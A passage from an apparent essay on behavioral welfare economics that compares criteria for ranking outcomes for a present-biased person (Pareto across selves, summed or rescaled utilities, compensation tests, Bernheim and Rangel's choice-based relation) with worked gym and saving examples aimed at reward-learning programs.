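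At 40, the saver can prefer the first plan to the actual path despite repeatedly abandoning it. Given the savings they have, they would like to spend more from now on, but they also wish their younger selves had saved even more than the plan required, and the actual path leaves them with less than the plan would have. The simulation covers one income profile with no uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the selves would always prefer the first plan. It does show that they can agree that the plan is better than the actual path while disagreeing about each month's spending.

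### A ranking with gaps

A learner that adopted the Pareto criterion would output a partial ranking instead of a utility function, leaving some pairs of paths unranked. Most reward learners feed a planner that maximizes a score, which a partial ranking does not provide. The planner could only use the ranking to discard paths that are worse than some other available path.

How much the criterion can rule out depends on which paths it compares. In the earlier example, a one-hour job grows 5 percent longer with each week of delay, and this week's self (with β = 0.95) slightly prefers to wait a week. Next week's self would rather find the job done, so the criterion doesn't rank the two options. But to this week's self, waiting two weeks feels like 0.95 × 1.1025, or about 1.05 hours, which is worse than doing the job now. No later self wants the delay either, so the criterion ranks doing the job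 now above waiting two weeks or more.

A program that each week compares only doing the job now with doing it next week will therefore find no ranking 51 times in a row. If it never steps in, a naive person will put the job off until the deadline. A program that compares whole schedules would find in week 1 that the criterion ranks doing the job at once above doing it at the deadline.

Comparing whole schedules doesn't help with a single temptation, such as skipping the gym this morning. The selves disagree, so the program has no ranking, but it must still either send the car or not. If its rule is to do nothing without a ranking, self 1 stays in bed, the same outcome as under a program that serves the acting self.

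## Can the selves' utilities be added together?

Adding up the selves' utilities always gives a ranking, even where the Pareto criterion gives none. On the morning of day 1, going to the gym lowers self 1's utility by 2 and raises self 2's by 12, so the total rises by 10 and the program orders the car.

This sum treats a unit of self 1's utility as worth the same as a unit of self 2's, but neither self's choices can confirm that the two are equal. If all of self 1's utilities are multiplied by 7, self 1 still ranks the options the same way and makes the same choices. But the total now falls by 2 (−14 + 12), so the program leaves the person in bed.

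Economists face the same difficulty when they add up different people's utilities. It seems milder within one person, because every self's formula contains the same per-period utility u. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, think that u supplies a common unit, since the person uses it to trade off one date against another. They add that we must further assume this is the right unit for measuring welfare.

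### Equal weights and the past

Suppose the selves' utilities share a common unit and every self gets the same weight. Suppose also that there are three days, β = ½, δ = 1, and each self ignores the past. The table shows how much each self cares about each day's utility.

| | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Self 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Self 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

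Adding the selves' utilities favors late consumption, because three selves care about day 2 and only one cares about day 0. If a treat is worth 10 today, 7 tomorrow and 5.5 the day after, the totals are 10, 10.5 and 11. A program that maximized the total would make the person wait two days for a treat that had lost nearly half its value. It would also sign the person up for the gym at any price below 12, even though joining lowers long-run utility at any price above 4.

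For a time-consistent person with β = 1, the totals are 1, 2 and 3, which tilt even more toward the last day. So present bias doesn't cause the tilt.

The tilt disappears if each self values past days the same way it values future ones. The three zeros in the table become ½, and each day's weights add up to 2. The sum of the selves' utilities is then twice long-run utility, so it ranks paths as the long-run criterion does. For example, buying and exercising is worth 1 to self 0, −2.5 to self 1 and 7.5 to self 2, which adds up to 6, twice the long-run utility of 3.

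Naik and Reck prove a general version of this result. If a planner gives all the present-biased selves equal weight, the planner's ranking is the long-run one, even if the planner doesn't regard present bias as a mistake. This defense of the long-run criterion is attractive because it relies on fairness between selves rather than on the claim that present bias is an error.

The result depends on a particular assumption about the past. In their model, self t values a whole life at

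δ^t u(t) + β × (the sum of δ^s u(s) over every other day s)

where s runs over days before t as well as after it. Each day's own self gives it a weight of δ^s and each of the others gives it βδ^s. With T selves, day s therefore gets a total of δ^s[1 + β(T − 1)]. The bracket is the same for every day, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

For choices about the present and future, the formula matches the usual one. But it discounts by δ from a fixed date, not self t's own day, so when δ is below 1, self t gives past consumption more weight the longer ago it happened. With annual values of β = 0.55 and δ = 0.96, a thirty-year-old would put about 1.7 times as much weight on an apple eaten at age three as on one eaten today. This is close to the implication that Caplin and Leahy found hard to accept.

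If the selves instead discount the past as they discount the future, adding their utilities with equal weights no longer gives the long-run ranking. With β = ½ and δ = 0.8, the three days get total weights of 1.72, 1.8 and 1.72, whereas long-run utility would give them weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The middle day gets the largest total because it is at most one day away from any self.

Naik and Reck concede that their treatment of the past is "philosophically confusing", but defend it by analogy with the prisoner's dilemma. When economists call mutual betrayal inefficient, they must assume that each player has preferences about the other player's choice, despite not controlling it. Naik and Reck argue that a self can likewise have preferences about days it can no longer change. That seems right, but the argument doesn't show what those preferences are, and choices can't either.

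*Past and Future* (Ray, Vellodi and Wang, 2024) models people whose memories of past consumption affect how they feel, and who can therefore anticipate regret when they choose. If people do act on the regret they expect, their choices today may give indirect evidence of how their later selves will look back on them. A learner would still have to separate that regret from the ordinary future costs the person expects.

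Naik and Reck's result also requires β to be constant over a lifetime. If a person is present-biased when young but not when old, equal weights count the young selves' extra enjoyment of the moment with nothing later to balance it.

### Why should the first self decide?

Caplin and Leahy object to the standard practice of ranking outcomes by the utility of the person's initial self. They call it the "dictatorship of the present" and say it has the usual merits and faults of a dictatorship. It settles questions quickly, but possibly at the expense of the person's later selves.

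Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, gives an example of what can go wrong. Someone commits to climbing Everest without oxygen next year, despite the danger, to boast about it at a party tonight. The self at the party gets the whole benefit, and a later self has to do the climbing.

Caplin and Leahy's conclusion that the planner should be more patient than the person applies even to people with no present bias. Suppose such a person discounts next year by δ = 0.95. Self 0 gives year 1 a weight of 0.95 relative to year 0. Self 1 gives year 1 full weight and, if selves discount the past, gives year 0 less than that. Any planner who gives self 1's utility any weight will therefore put more relative weight on year 1 than self 0 does.

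Even a small weight on later selves can make a large difference to how the planner discounts. Suppose each self ignores the past and discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 a year, and the planner gives self 0 a weight of 1 and every later self a weight of 0.05. Year 1 then gets a weight of 0.95 from self 0 and 0.05 from self 1. The total is 1, the same as for year 0, and every later year also totals 1, so the planner doesn't discount at all.

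Caplin and Leahy say that the direction of the tilt requires only an aversion to dictatorship, while the exact weights require utilities that are comparable across selves. A learner might therefore be confident that the program should lean toward the future without knowing how far. But the direction also depends on how much later selves care about the past. Under Naik and Reck's assumption, they care so much about earlier days that adding up the selves' utilities leaves the planner exactly as patient as the long-run self.

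A critic might reply that nobody knows better than the person how much the future matters to them. Caplin and Leahy treat this claim as something to establish case by case rather than assume. They also suggest acting through prices, for example by subsidizing saving, so that people still make their own decisions. The objection is weaker when applied to a person's later selves, who had no say in the decision.

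Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, extend the argument to generations made up of many different people. Their planner discounts at a constant rate, gives weight to everyone, and prefers one plan to another whenever every member of every generation does. If everyone has the same per-period utility and is present-biased, and the horizon is long, the planner's discount factor must be at least the long-run factor of the least patient person. If people's tastes differ enough, the planner must be more patient than the most patient of them.

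For a single present-biased person, with selves in place of generations, that lower limit is δ. Long-run utility is then the least patient of the steady rankings that respect agreement among the selves. Someone who accepts the case against dictatorship has no obvious reason to choose the least patient one.

A program that adds up the selves' utilities also needs a rule for past selves. Suppose it recalculates each day and counts only current and future selves, with β = ½ and δ = 1. A treat is worth 10 tomorrow or 7 the day after. Today the totals are 1.5 × 10 = 15 and 2 × 7 = 14, so the program schedules the treat for tomorrow. The next day, today's self no longer counts, so the weights fall to 1 and 1.5. The totals become 10 and 10.5, and the program postpones the treat by a day.

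The program is now inconsistent too, though it puts off pleasures where the person would put off chores. Keeping the past selves in the sum would prevent this, but the sum would then include the utilities of people who can no longer gain or lose anything. Caplin and Leahy show that, for a time-consistent person, a planner who drops past selves can make consistent plans only by giving extra weight to the current self. This is the quasi-hyperbolic pattern applied to selves, and the weights of 1 and 0.05 in the earlier example follow it.

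### Scaling each self from 0 to 1

If the selves' utilities have no common unit, a planner can create one by rescaling them. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, set each self's utility to 0 at its worst available option and 1 at its best, and then add the utilities. Multiplying one self's original utility by 7 doesn't change the sum, because the rescaling cancels it.

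Peitler and Schlag derive the rule from conditions like those that Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 cannot all hold at once. The planner's ranking must be consistent over gambles, agree with any unanimous preference, and treat individuals alike. Arrow also required that the ranking of two options not depend on which other options are available. Peitler and Schlag relax this by letting the removal of an option change the ranking of the rest, unless every individual is indifferent between that option and some gamble over those that remain. With enough possible options, the only rule that meets their conditions is the sum of the scaled utilities.

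For the three gym paths, it gives these scores.

| Path | Self 0 | Self 1 | Self 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and exercise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Buy and stay home | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do not buy | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

Buying and exercising wins, as it does under long-run utility. If membership costs 3, not buying wins by 2 to about 1.67, because self 0 now prefers not buying too.

Now suppose the gym also offers a boot camp at the same price of 3, with an effort of 40 and the same benefit of 12. Every self finds it at least as bad as ordinary exercise, and selves 0 and 1 find it far worse. The boot camp stretches those two selves' scales so much that their objections to ordinary exercise become tiny on those scales. Buying and exercising now scores about 2.88 and not buying still scores 2, so the program's advice reverses even though nobody would take the boot camp.

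Peitler and Schlag regard some dependence on the menu as reasonable, because the available options help show how much is at stake for each individual. But whoever lists the paths a program considers can then influence which one it chooses. They also derive a version that scales each self's utility over everything possible in the setting, not only what is available now. This prevents a new offer from changing the ranking, but someone has to decide what counts as possible.

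On the morning of day 1 there are only two options, so the rule amounts to a vote. Each self gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other, however strong its preference. Selves 0 and 2 outvote self 1, so the program sends the car. If self 0 has no vote because its day is over, selves 1 and 2 tie.

Multiplying the selves' utilities is another way to avoid needing a common unit. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper about systems that serve many agents, suggests multiplying instead of adding when utilities at different times aren't comparable. Changing one self's unit then multiplies every option's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. But if we measure each self's gain from its worst path, all three gym paths score 0, because each is some self's worst.

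Peitler and Schlag apply their own rule to a person who divides a fixed sum over several periods and whose selves ignore the past. The rule recommends spending that rises over time. If u is the square root of the amount spent, β = ½ and δ = 1, it puts about 11, 29 and 59 percent of the money into three successive periods, whereas maximizing long-run utility would divide the money equally. They attribute this result to the assumption about the past, and they leave open whether it is plausible.

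One reason they give for preferring their rule to long-run utility is that long-run utility violates the Pareto principle. Their proof concerns a person with β = 1 whose selves ignore the past. Suppose δ = 1 and this person gives up 1 unit today for 1 more tomorrow. Self 0 is indifferent, self 1 gains, and no other self is affected. Under the strong Pareto principle this is an improvement, but long-run utility stays the same.

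The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover people with a present bias. Long-run utility equals a weighted sum of the selves' utilities. At β = 1, every self after the first has a weight of zero, so self 1's gain gets no weight in the long-run criterion. When β is below 1, every self has a positive weight. With β = ½, for example, self 0 is indifferent between 1 unit today and 2 tomorrow, but switching from 1 today to 2 tomorrow raises long-run utility by 1.

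So if selves ignore the past, the violation arises only for someone whose choices are already consistent, and even then long-run utility merely fails to break a tie. The same case troubles Caplin and Leahy, because at β = 1 the long-run criterion is the dictatorship of the first self. A present-biased person's long-run utility can go against a unanimous preference only if the selves value the past in some other way, as in the night-out example.

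### Would the later self pay?

Rasmusen uses money instead of a common unit of utility. Economists often approve a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not the winners actually do so. Rasmusen applies this test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, to the selves of one person.

In the gym example, suppose that a unit of money is worth a unit of utility, there is no interest, and the person can't borrow. Self 2 offers self 1 a payment P for going. Self 1 gains P but gives half weight to self 2's loss of P, so the payment is worth only P/2 to self 1. Self 1 needs at least 2, so P must be at least 4. Self 2 gains 12 from the exercise and would pay any amount below that, so the test favors the car.

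Rasmusen's example is a cigarette that gives 1 unit of pleasure now and does harm α later. A ban passes the test if α is greater than 1 + r, where r is the interest rate. This condition doesn't include β, so a ban could pass for someone with no present bias, or for someone whose first self cares nothing about the future and would see no reason for it.

Self 2 can't pay self 1 directly, but a program could arrange the payment by giving the person 6 this morning and taking back 6 tomorrow. Self 1 would then gain 1 from going, self 2 would gain 6, and self 0 would also gain. With the payment included, going would satisfy even the Pareto criterion.

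The scheme works only if the person can't already move money between the two days. Someone with a credit card could have borrowed the 6 and stayed in bed. Someone who is saving values an extra dollar tomorrow at least as much as one today, so bringing a dollar forward doesn't reward them. Rasmusen shows that when a time-consistent person is saving or can borrow freely, the test no longer supports a ban on smoking. When a present-biased person is saving, the test can still support a ban because an earlier self might pay for it, but only for a narrower range of harms.

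The test's result also depends on which self holds the money. If self 0 can borrow against all future income and spends it, self 2 has nothing to offer, however much the cigarette will hurt. Rasmusen remarks that regulators worry most about the young and the poor, and that these are the people most likely to be unable to borrow. On this account, a ban would help them because their later selves have money that their present selves can't yet reach, not because they judge badly.

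When nobody makes the payment, self 1 loses, and the possibility of compensation does not make up for that loss. Rasmusen illustrates this with two neighbors. Smith has a dog and would rather have Jones's cat, and Jones would rather have the dog. If the dog moves and the cat stays, the animals fight and both owners are worse off, even though completing the trade would have helped them both.

Self 1 may also turn down a payment from self 2 that it would accept from a stranger, because it cares about self 2. Rasmusen therefore prefers to ask what each self would pay a third party to get its way. Self 2 would pay up to 12 for the exercise and self 1 up to 2 to avoid it, so the program sends the car.

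This amounts to adding up the selves' gains in dollars, which assumes that a dollar matters equally to each of them. According to Naik and Reck, money can serve as a common measure only if there is some starting point at which the person is equally well off under every set of preferences being compared, and from which any extra amount of money is worth the same under all of them. That may hold for a person's selves on two mornings in the same week. It is much less likely for a student and the same person at fifty, because a dollar matters less to the fifty-year-old, who could easily outbid the student.

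## What follows from the person's choices alone?

Adding up welfare across selves requires a common unit, and the person's choices don't supply one. Choices also don't show whether β is an error or how a self regards its past. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel try to judge a person's welfare without settling any of this. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available.

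Some economists judge welfare by choices because they think choices reveal what a person really wants. Bernheim and Rangel instead treat choices as deserving respect in themselves, so a utility function is only a compact way to predict choices. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, adds the practical argument that if someone always chooses A over B, and nobody can get them to choose B without misleading, confusing or coercing them, then A is probably better for them.

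### Options and circumstances

A choice situation in this framework consists of a set of options and the circumstances in which the person chooses among them, which Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition can change what the person picks, but it doesn't matter to someone judging the result. Examples are the order of a list, which option is the default, and the time of the decision. For a present-biased person, the ancillary condition is a decision tree showing what they can decide on each day, what each decision rules out later, and when they can commit themselves.

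Suppose a gym member chooses between going to the gym on Monday and staying home. The member picks the gym if the decision is made on Sunday evening and can't be changed, but stays home if it is made on Monday morning, even though the options are the same.

Whether a feature of a choice belongs to the option or to the circumstances isn't always obvious. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its color belongs to the option. The effect of the time of a choice depends on who is choosing, as with the member in the warm bed, so the time belongs to the circumstances.

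The analyst must also choose the welfare-relevant domain, which is the set of choice situations that count when judging welfare. It can include every situation the theory of behavior covers, and anyone who leaves some out has to give a reason.

The unambiguous choice relation, P*, ranks option x above option y if the person never picks y in any situation in the domain that offers both. The person need not pick x, since a third option may be better still. In the gym example, the member picks each option over the other at some time, so P* leaves the two unranked.

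A single contrary choice blocks a ranking, however odd the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam when the shop has only one other flavor, whatever that flavor is, but buys nothing when the shop has thirty. P* leaves open whether buying nothing is best for this shopper, who chose it from the full range, or strawberry is best, because the shopper takes it whenever the decision is easy.

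### No cycles and no overruled choices

If a program ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, it could charge the person for each supposed improvement and bring them back to where they started. P* never produces such a cycle. If it did, the person would never pick B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available. They have to pick something when offered all three, but the cycle would rule out every option.

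The proof relies on the domain including every finite set of options. Suppose someone choosing from pairs takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, which forms a cycle. If the person takes A when all three are available, A and C become unranked and the cycle disappears. This also shows that P* need not be transitive, since A still ranks above B and B above C, but A and C are unranked.

P* also never overrules a choice. If the person picks y from a set in any situation that counts, P* ranks nothing else in that set above y. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* ranks as many pairs as any rule with this property can. If another rule ranks x above y where P* does not, the person sometimes picks y when x is available, so that rule overrules a choice. A program that always serves the long-run self overrules the choice made on Monday morning, and one that always serves the acting self overrules the choice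 made on Sunday evening.

The noise formula that Evans and colleagues used gives every option some chance of being picked, so P* applied literally would not rank any option above another. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if a person's choices always come close to the best by some ordinary utility function, P* comes close to that function's ranking. The noise formula doesn't meet this condition because it allows large random slips, though rarely. A learner that uses it has to decide which choices were slips and discard them before applying P*.

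If a person can face every set of options in every circumstance and maximizes some utility function in each circumstance, P* coincides with the Pareto criterion, with one self for each circumstance. The first condition fails for present bias because some options aren't available in some circumstances. For example, nobody can decide on Wednesday what to eat on Tuesday. The (β, δ) model therefore needs its own result.

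### The rule for a present-biased person

Theorem 4 of Bernheim and Rangel gives that result for the full domain, which includes every conceivable decision tree. It assumes that the person foresees their later choices perfectly, so it doesn't directly cover a naive person. It also assumes that consuming nothing in a period gives zero utility and that utility can rise without limit.

Let U be the first self's utility from a path, and let W be the value of the same path discounted by βδ in every period:

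U = u(0) + β[δu(1) + δ²u(2) + ...]

W = u(0) + βδu(1) + (βδ)²u(2) + ...

Here u(0) is the utility of what happens on day 0. P* ranks path A above path B exactly when W(A) is greater than U(B). U and W give the same weights to the first two periods, but W gives less weight to everything later. The comparison therefore uses a lower value for path A than the first self puts on it, but uses the first self's own value for path B.

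Suppose β = ½ and δ is approximately 1. Path A gives utilities of 2, 8 and 8 on three successive days, so its W is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. A therefore beats (7, 0, 0), which the first self values at 7, but not (9, 0, 0).

This is strange, because the first self values A at 2 + ½(8 + 8) = 10 and (9, 0, 0) at only 9. If selves ignore the past, the later selves also prefer A, since (9, 0, 0) leaves them with nothing. P* can fail to rank A first only if the person takes (9, 0, 0) in some decision tree where A is available. The following tree is an example.

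- On day 0, the person either takes 9 and gets nothing afterward, or takes 2 and continues.
- On day 1, a person who continued either takes 8 that day and 8 the next, or takes 12.1 that day and nothing the next.

Self 1 values the two 8s at 8 + ½(8) = 12, so it takes the 12.1. Self 0 foresees this and values continuing at 2 + ½(12.1) = 8.05, so it takes the 9. The person could have reached A by continuing and then turning down the 12.1, but self 1 wouldn't have turned it down.

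No tree can make the person take (7, 0, 0) instead. Self 1 can always get the two 8s, which it values at 12, so it will give them up only for something it values at least as highly. The worst such alternative for self 0 gives self 1 the full 12 immediately. Self 0 gives that 12 half weight, so it values this path at 2 + 6 = 8, which is still more than 7.

In longer paths, a later self could divert the person in the same way on every day after the first. A benefit on day t can be multiplied by βδ at each of the t steps, so W discounts it by (βδ)^t.

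A path that is better on every day may still not beat a worse one. The first self values (1.9, 7.9, 7.9) at 9.8, so in the same tree it would commit to this path rather than continue toward (2, 8, 8). Bernheim acknowledges this result and suggests that anyone uncomfortable with it is implicitly judging that such a tree shouldn't count.

### Long horizons and bad days

Because W discounts so steeply, Theorem 4 ranks few paths when periods are short and the horizon is long. Suppose β is 0.95, a mild bias, δ is nearly 1, and each period is a day. Over a week, a path that gives 1 unit of utility a day beats any path that gives less than about 0.9 a day. Over a year, the path that gives 1 a day has a W of only about 20, while the first self values a path that gives 0.1 a day at about 35, so the first path doesn't beat the second. Bernheim and Rangel say the criterion may be useful only for short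 problems, such as brief procrastination, and not for retirement.

This criterion has one advantage over the Pareto criterion with selves who ignore the past. As β approaches 1, W approaches U, so the criterion becomes the ordinary ranking for a consistent person and doesn't retain the odd result that saving everything for the last period can't be improved on.

The assumption that utility has a floor of zero also matters. Bernheim and Rangel note that P* ranks nothing if utility can both rise and fall without limit. The gym example includes negative utilities, so we need to assume a worst possible day, say one with an effort of 8. Adding 8 to every day's utility then puts the floor at zero without changing any choice.

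| Path | Value to self 0 (U) | Value at βδ a day (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and exercise | 17 | 12 |
| Buy and stay home | 15 | 13 |
| Do not buy | 16 | 14 |

The highest W is 14 and the lowest U is 15, so P* ranks no path above any other. It doesn't even rank not buying a membership above paying for one and staying home. A program that used the full domain would have no basis for choosing what to do for this member.

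When Theorem 4 ranks two paths, its ranking always matches the first self's, because W(A) is never more than U(A). It can therefore contradict the long-run criterion. For example, it ranks (6, 0, 0) above (0, 0, 10), since 6 is more than ½(10), but the long-run criterion ranks the second path higher. If the person had lived through one earlier, empty day on which they could have committed to the 10, P* would leave the two paths unranked.

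### Keeping only one-shot commitments

The tree that spoiled path A relies on a conflict between self 0 and self 1. One could say that a choice made in stages reflects such a conflict, while a choice that settles everything at once reflects a single perspective. Bernheim and Rangel therefore consider excluding staged choices from the welfare-relevant domain and keeping only one-shot commitments.

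This gives the result mentioned earlier in support of the long-run criterion. Their Theorem 11 shows that when someone divides a fixed sum over a lifetime, a spending plan is optimal exactly when it maximizes U, the first self's utility. The theorem assumes that the person can move money between periods at a fixed interest rate and that each extra unit spent in a period adds less utility than the one before.

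If two plans differ in today's spending, the person has to choose between them today, so only the first self's choice counts. If two plans are identical until day 30, the person could commit to one of them on any day up to then. The choices of all the selves up to day 30 then count, and if those selves disagree, the plans are unranked.

The selves up to day 30 don't protect many of the plans that self 0 dislikes, because self 0 can nearly always find a third plan that changes today's spending slightly. For example, self 0 prefers (2, 8, 8) to (2, 12.5, 0), but self 1 would commit to the 12.5, so P* ranks neither above the other. If the first plan is instead (1.9, 8, 8), the two plans differ on day 0, so only self 0 ever chooses between them. It values (1.9, 8, 8) at 9.9 and (2, 12.5, 0) at 8.25, so P* ranks (1.9, 8, 8) higher, even though that plan is slightly worse than (2, 8, 8).

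The proof of Theorem 11 uses this device. It is valid, but it makes self 1's authority look rather accidental. Self 1 would like the 12.5 just as much in both comparisons, but a tenth of a unit on the previous day removes its objection.

The first self's criterion differs from the long-run criterion only in the weight it gives the first period, which it doubles if β is ½. Suppose someone has a fixed sum to spend, with no interest, δ = 1, and utility equal to the logarithm of spending. Over three periods, the first self spends 50, 25 and 25 percent, while the long-run self spends a third in each. Over 365 days, the first self spends twice as much on the first day as on any other, but only about 0.3 percent less than an equal share on each later day. So for problems like this, the two criteria nearly agree when the first period is short.

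A short first period doesn't help when much of what matters falls within it. The result also depends on which day the program treats as the first. If the program starts the model on the morning of a gym visit, going and staying home differ on the first day, so only that morning's self counts. That self values going at −2, so staying home ranks higher. If the program starts the model the evening before, self 0 could have committed to going, and the two options are unranked. Neither starting point ranks going above staying home, although going is better by 4 under the long-run criterion.

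### When a choice shouldn't count

An analyst can leave out other choices besides staged ones. Bernheim and Rangel use the word "suspect" for situations like that of the American visitors in Britain, where outside evidence shows that the person misread the options. In another of their examples, someone picks x when they hear the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. We would respect the choice of x if we learned that the room was dark, or if an eye doctor or a brain scan showed that the person couldn't see the text.

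A simple quiz can be enough to show that a person misunderstood a choice. If a gym member cancels the car to class without knowing that the class charges $20 for absence, that is a reason to give the cancellation less weight. When there is no hard evidence of a misunderstanding, Bernheim and Rangel would provisionally mark the choice situation as suspect, then check whether including it changes the conclusions. If nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose understanding is intact.

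In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim gives an exact definition of a mistake that doesn't refer to the person's true preferences. In his example, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, which she likes better than apples, and takes it. Her choice is a mistake if she would have taken the red box after looking inside both. Misremembering alone doesn't make it a mistake, because she might also like pears better than apples.

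By this definition, present bias alone is not a mistake. The member in bed may know exactly how hard the class is and how much good it would do, and still stay in bed. To call that a mistake, the program would need evidence that the member has some fact wrong. Bernheim accepts the evidence on addiction but doesn't extend it to inconsistent choice in general. He points out that many cultures value living in the moment, and that few people on their deathbeds wish they had worked more. He wonders whether economists who recommend the long-run criterion as a general principle are hard workers who think everyone else should be like them.

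The 2016 paper also changes the justification for the framework. Bernheim now doubts that people carry complete preferences in their heads. He thinks it more likely that they weigh the many parts of their experience only when they have to choose, and that the weights depend on what is salient at the time. If so, the member makes one weighting on Sunday evening and another on Monday morning, and there is no hidden preference behind them for a learner to find. He still uses P* to combine conflicting judgments. His 2018 handbook chapter with Dmitry Taubinsky, *Behavioral Public Economics*, builds on the same framework.

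### Who sets the default?

The most common complaint about P* is that it leaves too much unranked, especially where a program has the most control. Suppose the member goes to the gym whenever the car comes automatically and stays home whenever they have to order it. The options are the same either way, and the program must pick one arrangement. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, show that P* can never favor either arrangement, because each leads the person to pick a different option from the same set, so P* ranks neither option above the other. They conclude that justifying such a nudge requires an assumption about mistakes that goes beyond the choices themselves.

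Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity and think it accurately reflects what the choices show. Benkert and Netzer's rival approach does no better with this example. They assume that the analyst knows exactly how each arrangement distorts the person's choices, and then work backward to the preferences. But if the person takes the default, the choices show only what the default was. Benkert and Netzer prove that in such cases no amount of observation can show that one arrangement is worse than another.

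Even when P* can't rank two options, it can give a range for the value of moving from one to the other. Bernheim and Rangel define two sums of money, one certainly enough to make up for a change and one certainly too little. For the gym visit, suppose that money changes hands on day 1 and each unit is worth one unit of utility. Self 1 would need to be paid 2 to go. The evening before, self 0 would agree to pay up to 4 for a firm booking. If we count one-shot decisions at both times, the visit is worth between −2 and 4.

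The lower figure is the acting self's, and the upper is the long-run criterion's. If the health benefit were 20 instead of 12, the range would run from 2 to 12. A program could then send a car costing less than 2 without overruling the member at either time. This seems to me the most useful form of the framework for a learner, since a range wholly above or below zero settles the decision.

### Options the person never noticed

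P* can also rank options that it should leave unranked. A person who doesn't notice an option will never pick it, and P* may then rank it below everything they did notice.

Benkert and Netzer describe a shopper who sees four products on a search site, two to a page, and looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available. The shopper truly prefers the products in the order c, a, b, d. When a and b are on the first page, the shopper behaves as if the order were a, b, c, d. When a and d are on the first page, the shopper behaves as if it were a, d, c, b. In both cases the shopper chooses a over c, so P* wrongly ranks a above c.

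An analyst who knows how the shopper searches can learn more from the same two records. The shopper's choices between products on the same page reveal the true preference, so a and c are each better than b and d. The analyst can't tell which of a and c is better, but can tell that both belong on the first page. Benkert and Netzer prove that two or three records are always enough for this type of shopper. For some other types, the number can be as high as 23 with four products.

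In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay infer what people notice from changes in their choices. They assume that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't affect which other options the person notices. If someone picks x from a menu, and picks something else once y is removed, they must have noticed y and preferred x to it. The method can therefore rank x above y even if the person picks y when only those two are available. P* leaves such a pair unranked, because the person has picked each when the other was available.

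Bernheim and Rangel can reply that these situations are suspect. If browsing data show that the shopper never opened the second page, the analyst should drop every choice in which a and c were on different pages. P* then gives the right answer, because the shopper takes c when both are on the same page. But the analyst needs the browsing data, or a theory of attention, to know which choices to drop.

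### Should the learner trust a model instead?

A reward learner normally assumes a process that turns preferences into choices, then uses it to infer the preferences from the choices. Bernheim calls this behavioral revealed preference, and several economists would apply the same method to welfare. Bernheim discusses a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which a person first eliminates whole categories of options and then picks the one they prefer from those that remain. Manzini and Mariotti argue that economists should state a model that choices could refute, work out what it implies for welfare, and rely on it until the evidence goes against it.

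Bernheim objects that several models can pass the same tests but have different implications for welfare. He lists five accounts of a person who behaves exactly as the (β, δ) model predicts.

- The person's true utility is the long-run one, and an irrational pull toward the present distorts it.
- The person's true utility discounts by βδ in every period, and an irrational worry about the distant future makes them too patient.
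- A patient planner and an impulsive doer bargain over each decision, and β is the planner's bargaining power.
- The person has a separate self for each point in the decision tree, not just for each date.
- The person is consistent but finds some sets of options tempting.

All five of these predict the same choices, so no record of choices can refute one without refuting the others, and P* gives the same output under each. Yet a program based on the first would send the car more often than one based on the second.

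The labels in a model may also be interchangeable. In an example from Bernheim, people choose the most noticeable option among those that are good enough. The same formula could also describe people choosing the best option among those that are noticeable enough. The two readings predict identical behavior but differ in which part of the formula represents the person's good.

I think this is a strong objection to inferring welfare from a fitted model, though P* doesn't entirely remove the need for models. Benkert and Netzer argue that even standard welfare economics relies on some assumption about how choice relates to welfare. P* also covers choices that nobody has observed. Members A and B of the earlier gym behaved identically toward ordinary membership but would respond differently to a binding contract. P* is the same for both if it is based only on their recorded choices. To include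 the contract, the learner has to offer it to them or use a model to predict their responses.

Bernheim suggests also using other kinds of data, such as people's ratings of how satisfied they are, to predict choices that haven't been observed. The ratings serve only to predict what people would choose if they had the chance and understood the options, not as proof that people with high ratings are better off.

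He also argues that his framework would reach the same answer if there were good evidence for a model. Suppose researchers established that someone settles for any acceptable option when choosing from more than two. The analyst could then count only choices between two options, and P* would recover that person's preferences. The remaining disagreement is over what to do before such evidence exists. Manzini and Mariotti would use the best surviving model, while Bernheim would leave the conflicting choices unranked.

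### Opportunity instead of welfare

Robert Sugden rejects attempts to derive welfare from incoherent preferences. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he judges a person's situation by the opportunities it gives them, without asking whether their preferences are consistent or which choices serve them best. On this view, it is good for the gym member to be able to go or stay home, whichever they turn out to want.

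P* doesn't require coherent preferences either, since it has no cycles however erratic the choices are. Unlike Sugden's approach, it still uses choices to judge which outcome is better. The difference matters most for commitments. A member who would pay 3 to make staying home impossible has fewer opportunities afterward, so the arrangement does worse by Sugden's criterion. Bernheim and Rangel would count the wish to be bound as a choice like any other and compare it with what the member chooses in the morning.

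Sugden's criterion gives a program good reason to make the car easy to order and easy to cancel. It is less helpful in deciding whether to send the car unasked, because the member can go or stay home either way.

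## What changes if the person is naive rather than sophisticated?

Bernheim and Rangel's rule for a present-biased person assumes people foresee their own later choices. A naive person who buys a gym membership and then stays home did not foresee staying home. The person's believed present bias, β̂, affects what a program should infer from a choice and how the person will respond to the program's help. For some criteria, it also affects which outcomes count as better.

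### What a refusal shows

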